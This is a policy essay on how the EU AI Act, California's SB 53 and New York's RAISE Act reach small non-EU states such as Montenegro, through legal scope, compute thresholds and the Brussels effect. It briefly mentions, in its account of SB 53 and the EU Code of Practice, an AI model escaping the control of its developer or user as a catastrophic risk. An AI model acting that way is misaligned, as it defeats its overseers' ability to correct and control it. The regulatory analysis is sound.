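# How frontier AI rules reach small states outside the EU and the United States

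## What are frontier AI rules, and where does their legal force end?

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which starts to apply in January 2027. All three require developers to assess how their models could cause large-scale harm and to report on it. They differ a good deal in who gets the report and whose harm counts.

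An American company might offer the same chatbot, running on the same model, in Dubrovnik, Croatia, and in Herceg Novi, roughly 50 kilometres down the coast in Montenegro. Croatia has been an EU member since 2013, while Montenegro has been negotiating its entry since 2012. Because the company offers the model in the EU, it must give the European Commission documents and incident reports, and the Commission can fine it. The EU AI Act gives Montenegro's authorities no power over the company. A user in Herceg Novi may well benefit from the safety work the company did for the EU, since the model is the same, but has no legal claim to that benefit. In most cases, the company could offer Montenegro a different version without breaching the Act.

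### The terms and the countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The AI Act uses a broader term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The Act adds a stricter tier for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It also separates the model, which is the trained network, from the AI system, which is the product around it, such as a chat app with its interface, filters and account settings. The Act's scope clause treats models and systems differently.

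*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. So OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a bank in Zagreb whose staff draft letters with it is a deployer. Someone at home asking it for a recipe is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

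The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds member states such as Croatia directly, without their parliaments having to copy it into national law. Each member state must first write an EU directive into national law, as happened with the 2019 copyright directive, on which part of the AI Act relies. Neither kind of law binds Montenegro, which the EU has formally accepted as a candidate for membership. By the day it joins, Montenegro must be able to apply the acquis, the whole body of EU law. Until then, an EU regulation has only as much force there as Montenegro's parliament chooses to give it.

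Montenegro is one of the six Western Balkan countries, with Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, North Macedonia and Serbia. All except Kosovo are candidates for EU membership, as is Moldova. Switzerland and the European microstates (Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Vatican City) border the EU or are surrounded by it but are not in the process of joining, though Liechtenstein adopts much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area. Small states on other continents deal with the same companies from further away. None of these countries had a vote on any of the three laws.

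### What the AI Act requires of companies that build models

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page contains four duties:

- The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.
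- It must give firms that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular it must find and respect the opt-outs by which authors and publishers reserve their works from text and data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office issued the template for this in July 2025, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes.

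Only the last of these duties entitles the public to read what the provider produces. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

A model enters the systemic-risk tier mainly because of how much computation was used to train it. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or foreseeing that it will, and may argue that its model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it has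 10,000 registered business users in the Union, a count that excludes businesses in Serbia or Albania.

For models in this tier, Article 55 adds duties that directly concern safety. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

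A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with the same exception for open-source models without systemic risk. The representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to hold the documentation and deal with the AI Office. The Act creates no such contact for regulators in a non-EU state such as North Macedonia.

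The duties are short and general, and most of the detail on how to meet them is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of systemic-risk models. The safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", such as two days for an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for one on a death.

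Signing the Code is voluntary. The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. It will probably face more questions, with less certainty about the answers.

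### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, or as safety parts in regulated products. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so press reports of a "delay" to the Act don't apply to those models.

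| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Fines on providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Compliance for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Same |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
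| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but Article 113 delayed until August 2026 the Commission's power to fine companies for breaching them. The Commission can now fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a guide to the Act by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it can also evaluate models itself and demand information or corrective measures. The heaviest measure is to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Act defines making a model available "on the market" as supplying it on the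 Union market. These rules would therefore not stop a company that had to withdraw a model in the EU from continuing to sell it in Montenegro.

When one company or corporate group makes both a model and the system built on it, such as a chat app, the Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole charge of supervising the system as well as the model. This covers the best-known chatbots, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products, policing and the courts. The AI Office can order access to a system, enter business premises in the EU, make a company's commitments legally binding, and charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The money goes to the EU's general budget.

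If a national authority in an EU member state such as Croatia suspects a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. Authorities in Montenegro, which is not a member, cannot make such a request.

### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower than the EU law. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

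The statute is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or one that discriminates against job applicants.

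A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces such risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the developers' duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

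SB 53 does not set a level of risk above which a model cannot be released. A company that follows its own framework, even a modest one, is more or less in compliance. The legal pressure comes from having to publish a policy and being liable for departing from it.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended act still differs from California's in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours), its oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, and its penalties, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

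The federal government could override both statutes, a power known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump acted without Congress, issuing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt much of state AI law.

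None of those steps repeals SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A presidential order cannot override a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. But those steps make the American duties depend on a dispute in which small foreign states have no part. No higher legislature can override the EU's rules, though the EU can loosen its own timetable within months, as the Omnibus showed.

### Do the thresholds still catch frontier models?

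All three laws use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability. The attraction is that a company can estimate it before the model exists. A common approximation for the first and usually largest stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) that are active for each piece of text, and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume systemic risk. California would not count it as a frontier model, and the developer would have to go to around 83 trillion tokens before it did.

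The laws count training computation slightly differently. The AI Act refers to cumulative computation, and its preamble includes work done before release to improve the model: initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward, which builds skills such as coding) or other material modification, but does not expressly mention synthetic data. New York's amended text uses California's figure of 10^26.

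A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that this figure is now too high to cover all of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish said the same on social media and added that these models include some that advanced the frontier. If so, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, and the law does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases them, though it can do so voluntarily.

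There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, in the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows the company's largest models to have used more. One model over the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, which must publish a framework and report incidents. Second, the company and the statute may count computation differently. The thread's opening post relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which fits California's definition. But 机器之心 describes the figure as the computation for a single training run, whereas SB 53 adds the computation for later modifications to the original model's total. A new model built on an older one could therefore be under 10^26 by the company's count and over it by the statute's.

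Still, as developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, increasingly capable models seem likely to fall below any fixed threshold. The EU is less exposed to this problem because its threshold is ten times lower than California's and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. Kaplan's statement does not put any Claude model below the EU threshold. California has a slower process, in which a state department must review the definitions every year, starting in 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's threshold matters most to anyone outside these jurisdictions who hopes to benefit from the rules.

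### Whom each law covers

Article 2 of the AI Act applies far beyond the EU, but mostly to companies. Its first clause covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a company in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris. Steptoe (2024), a law firm, reads the copyright duty as applying to training in any jurisdiction, as long as the model ends up on the EU market.

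A second clause covers providers and deployers in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a recruitment agency in Podgorica uses an AI system to rank applicants for a hotel in Split, the Act applies to the agency because the hotel uses the ranking in Croatia. The agency will have duties under the high-risk rules once they start in December 2027. If it ranks applicants for a hotel in Budva, on Montenegro's coast, this clause does not apply. The clause depends on where the output is used, so it does not protect people merely because they are in Montenegro. It also covers only AI systems. The Act applies to general-purpose models only if they are placed on the Union market.

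The list in Article 2 ends with "affected persons that are located in the Union", which leaves out everyone in Montenegro. If a bank in Zagreb uses AI to decide on a loan for a customer who lives in Herceg Novi, the bank is a deployer in the Union and has to meet its duties under the Act. But the clause on affected persons doesn't cover the customer, who therefore has a weaker claim to any right that the Act gives to individuals.

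The safety duties also focus on the Union. The *EU AI Act* defines systemic risk by "a significant impact on the Union market", and Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". This wording hardly matters for dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, which would threaten the Union wherever the attack began. It matters more for harm that stays local. A provider could thoroughly assess risks at Union level without checking whether its model is unusually good at producing false election news in Albanian or has weak safeguards in Macedonian. Montenegrin speakers are somewhat better placed, because their language is very close to Croatian, an official EU language.

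SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 2. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes deaths, injuries and property damage without saying where they must occur, so on a literal reading fifty-one deaths in Pristina count as much as fifty-one in Sacramento. In this respect the Californian law is geographically broader than the European one, but it covers far fewer kinds of harm, and Kosovo's government could not enforce it. New York's act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which includes practically every major commercial model.

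The laws also differ on models that a company has built but not released. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. California's duty to report on internal use has no such exemption. Anthropic's charts, as 机器之心 described them, included three such internal models, from August, September and November 2026. If these models are above 10^26 operations, California officials are more likely than EU officials to be the first to read about any risks they carry.

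### Three kinds of duty

The scope clauses establish only who has a legal right. Sorting the duties by what they produce helps show who benefits in practice.

| What the duty does | Examples | What follows for a user in Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model or its safeguards | Mitigating systemic risk, respecting copyright opt-outs, securing the weights | The same protection, if the company offers the same version there |
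| Publishes information | Training summary, safety framework, transparency report | Anyone can read it |
| Gives reports or powers to a named authority | Incident reports, technical documentation, inspections, fines | No local authority receives anything |

Duties that change the model are the most valuable to outsiders, because training a frontier model is expensive and a company has little reason to train a worse one for Montenegro. But much of what makes a chatbot safe is outside the trained network. For example, under the new ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, a system that could foreseeably produce such images is lawful only if it has reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the Omnibus lists possible safeguards. Some, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, change the model itself and so apply wherever it is used.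 Others are filters on prompts and outputs, restrictions on use, and channels for reporting abuse, which a company can switch on for Croatian accounts and leave off for Montenegrin ones. Giving users different features, safeguards or rights according to the country they are in is called geographic differentiation.

Published information is available across borders, so a ministry in Chișinău can read a transparency report on the day it comes out, as can a journalist or a bank deciding which model to buy. But they cannot demand more detail. The technical documentation behind the report goes to the AI Office and to national authorities in the EU, which must keep it confidential.

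Duties towards a named authority stop at the border almost completely. Take a death in Podgorica in which a chatbot played a part. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "the death of a person" and does not mention where, so a cautious provider might well report it to the AI Office. Nothing in the Act would make it tell anyone in Podgorica. The result is an enforcement gap, a situation in which people are exposed to a product but no authority can both apply a rule to its maker and make it comply. (What a harmed person could do about it in court is a separate problem.)

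Three routes could still carry some of this protection across the border. The first is market pressure, since a company may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product. This is one half of what scholars call the Brussels effect. The second is accession, because a candidate country has to adopt the EU's body of law, the acquis, and the EU ties funding and progress toward membership to stated reforms. The third is a company's decision to apply one safety policy worldwide, whether or not any law requires it.

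## When does market pressure carry rules into another country?

Market pressure can carry a rule into another country without the agreement of that country's government. Political scientists first described the pattern in the United States, where manufacturers that had to meet California's strict environmental and consumer rules often applied them to everything they made. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Her shorter account, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions for the effect to occur.

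### Bradford's five conditions

Market pressure carries a rule into another country only if the regulator governs a large market. A company can avoid the rule by leaving, so the market has to be worth more to it than the cost of complying. The EU has about 450 million people, and few global companies can afford to leave a market that size.

The regulator also needs the capacity to write workable rules and punish companies that break them. It has to want strict rules too, because a company that sells in several markets can often satisfy all their laws by meeting the strictest, as long as the laws don't contradict each other. A lax rule in a big market therefore gives the company no reason to change what it does elsewhere.

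Market pressure carries a rule into another country only if the rule's target is inelastic, meaning that it stays where it is when the rules tighten. Capital is elastic because an investor who dislikes a rule in Frankfurt can move the money to New York, whereas consumers rarely move abroad to get a different chatbot. A company also can't avoid the AI Act's duties for models by moving its laboratory out of the EU, because those duties depend on where it sells.

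Finally, the company's product or conduct must be non-divisible. Bradford uses this term when it is legally impossible, technically impossible or too expensive to keep different standards in different markets. For a frontier model, the main obstacle is the expense of training separate versions.

When these conditions hold, companies follow EU rules outside the EU, which is the de facto Brussels effect. Exporters that have already adjusted may then lobby their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same costs. If they succeed, the effect becomes de jure. In Bradford's account, the effects abroad are mostly a by-product of rules the EU writes for its own market, companies adjust reluctantly, and foreign governments are "passive spectators".

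### One product or two

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They analysed the Commission's April 2021 proposal, not the final Act. The proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, so most of their forecasts concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software and AI in medical devices.

Siegmann and Anderljung split a company's choice into two decisions. The company first decides whether the EU is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too or to keep a separate version for other countries. The cost of developing the compliant product doesn't affect the second decision, because the company has already paid it. The company weighs the running cost of compliance abroad, plus any sales it loses there to cheaper or less restricted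 rivals, against the cost of building, testing and documenting two products. With two versions, it also has to work out which customer should get which, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to cost little, since a company can usually go by the customer's IP address or app store.

Whether market pressure carries a rule into another country depends heavily on how early in development a company would have to split its product into two versions, which is known as forking. If a rule requires different training data or a more robust training method, the fork comes early and the company has to maintain two models. If it requires only a change to the finished product, the fork comes late and costs little. When the EU's rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

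Running costs also matter. Digital products usually cost a lot to develop and little to distribute, but compliance costs can keep rising as users are added. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. As long as people do this work, the number of moderators grows with the user base. The cost per user is probably higher in a small language, because a team that reads Macedonian serves few people.

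From these considerations they made tentative forecasts for the main duties in the proposal:

| Duty in the 2021 proposal | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Fairly likely | Often changes the underlying model, at a mostly fixed cost |
| Technical documentation | Fairly likely | Cheap to share once it exists |
| Risk management | Plausible | Companies tend to run one such process worldwide |
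| Quality of training data | Uncertain | Forces an early fork, but a demand for local data would force separate versions |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | Weakly | A company can add or remove the notice by country |
| Bans on certain uses | Mostly unlikely | A company can withhold the product from the EU alone |

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought it likely that EU requirements would spread abroad through some general-purpose models, if lawmakers added such models to the AI Act and if compliance meant changing how companies train them. Lawmakers did add them. By the same reasoning, adversarial testing should benefit users everywhere when it leads a company to retrain a model, but filters and reporting channels may not, because a company can add them after training for EU users only.

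A risk-management duty can also spread, less obviously, through the courts. If a company finds a fault while testing for the EU, an American court might ask why it didn't fix the fault for Americans. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that this could instead lead a company to keep separate products and risk teams for each market, so that what it learns about one product doesn't count against it in the other market.

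### A model with invented numbers

Two inequalities capture the core of these decisions. Let $p$ be a company's yearly profit per user before compliance, $n$ its number of users in the market that adopts a strict rule, $F$ the fixed yearly cost of meeting the rule, and $v$ the extra yearly cost per user, including lost sales. The company stays in that market if

$$pn > F + vn$$

Now take a country with $m$ users and no such rule, and let $D$ be the yearly cost of keeping a second, laxer version. The company offers the strict version there if

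$$vm < D$$

The fixed cost $F$ is missing from the second inequality because the company has already paid it.

The numbers that follow are invented. The company makes €10 per user and has 100 million users in the EU. It has 200,000 users in a country of 600,000 people, about the size of Montenegro. Meeting the strict rule costs €40 million a year plus 50 cents per user. A second version costs €20 million a year if it needs its own model, or €50,000 if it is only a setting that changes by country.

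| Situation | What the company compares, per year | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The EU adopts the strict rule | €1,000m profit, €90m compliance | Stays and complies |
| The small country has no rule; a laxer version needs its own model | €0.1m to extend, €20m to split | Offers the strict version |
| The small country has no rule; the safeguard is a setting | €0.1m to extend, €0.05m to split | Switches the safeguard off |
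| The small country adopts the strict rule; the EU has none | €2m profit, €40.1m compliance | Leaves |
| The small country copies the EU's rule | €2m profit, €0.1m extra compliance | Stays and complies |
| The small country copies the EU's rule and adds a local test costing €3m | €2m profit, €3.1m extra compliance | Leaves |

A small country can therefore inherit or copy a rule, but it can't impose its own. On these numbers, the company would need about 4.2 million users in a country before it accepted the strict rule there alone. If a third of the population uses the product, as in the example, the country would need nearly 13 million people. Serbia, the largest of the Western Balkan six, has fewer than 7 million. The six together have roughly 16 million, which would be just enough if they acted as one, though slightly different numbers would reverse that. Malta has somewhat fewer people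 than Montenegro and couldn't impose the rule alone either, but as an EU member it shares the whole market's bargaining power and votes on the rules.

The two cases in which the company leaves depend on the small country being able to enforce its law. If it can't, the company can also stay and ignore the law. A fine matters less the less likely the company is to pay it, and the authorities can seize little from a company with no office, staff or bank account in Podgorica.

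The small country is less likely to inherit the strict version once the rest of the world is taken into account. Suppose the company has another 900 million users in countries without the rule. Giving them the strict version would cost €450 million a year, while a second version costs €20 million, so the company makes two versions. Offering the laxer one in the small country then costs practically nothing and saves €0.1 million. A single worldwide version would be cheaper only if the strict version's extra cost per user were below about two cents. Testing a model before release could meet that condition because nearly all of its cost is fixed, but human review of complaints could not.

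A small country tends to get whichever version of a product the company has chosen for larger markets such as the United States, unless the company has a reason to group the country with the EU. That reason might be a shared language or the prospect of the country joining the EU soon. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15 per cent or more, with most of their estimates around 20 per cent. That is enough to keep companies in the EU, but most of their sales are elsewhere.

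### Balkan firms that sell into the EU

Market pressure also reaches the Balkans through the region's own firms. A company in Belgrade that sells CV-screening software to employers in Vienna is a provider under the AI Act. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a design that lets people oversee the system, even if Serbia's parliament passes no law of its own.

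Compliance could be expensive for a small firm. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission's assessment of the 2021 proposal put the extra cost at 6 to 10 per cent of the investment in a high-risk system. A study ordered by the Commission put it as high as 17 per cent, and estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a firm with €2 million in annual sales, the set-up alone would take roughly a tenth to a sixth of a year's revenue. These estimates are for an early draft of the law, and a firm that already has good procedures would pay less.

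In *Why the EU Needs to be a Better Neighbour* (2025), Philipp Lamprecht, director of the think tank ECIPE, argues that the EU gives too little attention to such costs. He writes about data protection and platform rules, not the AI Act, and finds that these rules have raised trade barriers for Western Balkan countries. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a country can avoid some of these barriers if the Commission declares its data protection "adequate", which lets personal data flow there more freely. Lamprecht cites evidence that digital trade has grown by 6 to 14 per cent for countries with this status. Most other EU digital laws have no such mechanism. Lamprecht also criticises how little the EU consults its neighbours before it finalises a rule.

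The best figures on the burden of compliance come from trade in goods. Barata da Rocha, Poitiers and Vujanović (2026), in *Challenges to the integration of the Western Balkans*, a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, calculated that complying with EU technical and food-safety rules costs Western Balkan exporters as much as an additional tariff of around 3 percentage points. They cite a survey in Serbia in which micro and small firms spent 40 per cent of their weekly working hours on compliance paperwork, and they conclude that mostly large firms have been able to use the region's better access to the EU market. Software firms avoid the border delays that exporters of goods face, which reached seven hours at the Croatian or Hungarian border in early 2026, but paperwork takes up a small firm's time whatever it sells.

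Firms put up with this because they need the EU market, which takes more than 60 per cent of the region's goods exports. Barata da Rocha and colleagues found that Serbia and North Macedonia had aligned relatively well with EU rules on trade in goods even though their progress towards membership had stalled. They attribute this alignment to the countries' trade ties with the EU. If software follows the same pattern, exporters could be among the first in the region to want an AI law that matches the EU's. However, Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU law, on environmental management and auditing, for which anyone had shown that companies' compliance led a foreign state to legislate.

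This route modestly benefits people in the region. The Belgrade firm probably can't afford two versions of its software, so a job applicant in Niš may well face the same tested product as an applicant in Vienna. But the applicant in Niš still has no rights under the Act, and the firm's compliance doesn't oblige the American company whose model it builds on to do anything for users in Serbia.

### What a product-safety law can carry

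Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the AI Act will probably spread, but they doubt that this would be good for fundamental rights. They note that the EU can legislate only in areas where its member states have given it the power to do so, and protecting fundamental rights is not in itself one of those areas. The Commission therefore based most of the Act on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and modelled it on product-safety law.

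Under that kind of law, a provider checks a product against technical requirements before selling it, usually without an outside assessor. Most of the duties apply to a small set of products that lawmakers consider dangerous. The Commission estimates that 85 to 95 per cent of AI systems in the EU are not high-risk. Almada and Radu argue that this approach gives limited protection to rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that other countries will import it along with its limits. They were also worried because they saw the EU trying to shape the Council of Europe's AI treaty, then under negotiation, along the lines of the AI Act. The treaty could have offered stronger protection to people in countries such as Serbia and Albania, which belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU.

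The objection has less force for the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends largely on the model and its safeguards, so testing before release makes sense, and the results are useful wherever people use the same version. Discrimination depends more on local conditions. Whether a bank in Tirana treats loan applicants fairly depends on how it uses the model, on its own data and on whether rejected applicants can appeal to someone. Even with a safer model, Albania would still need its own regulator and courts.

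### Standard-setter or one experiment among several

Ben Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether the EU is setting a global standard. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which no jurisdiction is in charge. Governments face a common problem without knowing which tools work, so each tries its own, watches the others and copies what seems to suit it. Their rules may or may not converge over time. Crum treats experimentalist governance and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum.

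He gives three reasons why AI may differ from earlier digital technologies. Its risks are more uncertain than those of, say, data processing. Companies have more to gain from regulation, because it helps the public trust their products. And a few giant companies may not come to dominate the market. He adds that the Act is procedural and open-ended, which makes it a poor template for a fixed global standard.

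The point about procedure fits the rules for frontier models well, since both the EU and California leave developers to work out much of the detail. Open-ended rules may also spread more easily than precise ones, because a company that has designed its own evaluation process to satisfy the Commission has little reason to run a different one for other countries. The point about market structure is weaker here, since training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it. Crum was writing less than a year after the Act entered into force, and he says it was too early to measure its effect.

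For a small state, the experimentalist account is more encouraging than Bradford's, because a government that can't impose a rule can still learn from those that can. But watching and adapting other countries' rules takes expert staff, and a ministry with only a few people for all digital policy may copy the EU's text anyway.

### The simplification drive and American pressure

In 2026 the debate shifted from whether the EU could set a global standard to whether it still wanted to. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, presents the vote as a concession to the United States and American technology companies that damages the EU's position as a standard-setter. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis,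 reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that their proposed changes did not go far enough and that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. But the EU had its own reasons to loosen the rules, including lobbying by European industry and worries about competitiveness, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

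Observers also disagree about how much the EU gave up. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) warned in March that changes presented as technical were substantive and could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), posted in September, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time. They disagree partly because they were judging different texts. The Delors Centre was writing about the proposals, which also covered data and cybersecurity law, while the Verfassungsblog post was about the AI amendments that Parliament adopted.

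The Omnibus did not change the duties for frontier models, so in principle a company has the same reasons as before to extend its EU safety work to other countries.

The damage to the de jure effect may be greater. In *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), an issue of his newsletter *AI, Law, and Otter Things*, Almada argued that the Act's influence was falling short of the Commission's hopes, partly because other countries now had rival models to choose from. He also pointed to a symbolic loss. When companies called regulation unworkable, legislators elsewhere had sometimes cited EU law and replied that if companies could comply in Europe, they could comply here. Opponents can now reply that Europe tried strict rules and regretted it, even though the EU amended most of the strict ones before they applied. Gautam Kamath and Chloe Teevan are less pessimistic in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*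 (2025). They note that resistance abroad was apparent well before the Omnibus, and argue that the EU can keep its influence if it works with other countries as partners.

Some evidence points the other way. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. This shows that foreign companies take the Act seriously, but not that they apply it to customers outside the EU, since a company that sells in the EU has to deal with the Act whatever it does elsewhere.

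The greater risk for the market route is that the EU keeps its rules for frontier models but doesn't enforce them. The Commission's power to fine model providers is only a few months old. If companies conclude that it won't use this power, they can do less safety work in the EU and will have less to extend to users elsewhere. Bradford predicted in 2014 that the greatest check on the EU's regulatory power would come from within the EU, and that foreign governments had only an "imperfect ability" to restrain it through sanctions or international institutions. The Omnibus is consistent with the first prediction. Lutnick's tariff condition is a test of the second. If the United States can get lenient enforcement by offering to lower steel tariffs, users in Montenegro will lose protection along with users in Croatia.

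## What did the EU's data protection law change outside the EU?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, so there is a long record of how companies and governments outside the EU responded to it. The law limits what companies may do with personal data and gives people rights over it, such as the right to see the data a company holds on them or have it deleted. National regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the earlier rules, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the member state.

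The GDPR covers any company in the world that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. It also covers companies established in the EU, wherever their users are. A student in Podgorica therefore has rights under EU law against a website run from Dublin, but not against one run from California. If market pressure spreads the GDPR's standards abroad, as Bradford's theory predicts, the effect should be visible in how companies outside the EU treat users outside the EU.

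### What websites changed

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the law changed websites' use of other firms' servers. When a page loads, it usually contacts outside servers that supply adverts, visitor statistics or videos, and each contact can pass on information about the visitor. The researchers followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each one contacted. They grouped the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site served an EU audience, judged from its web address, language and traffic.

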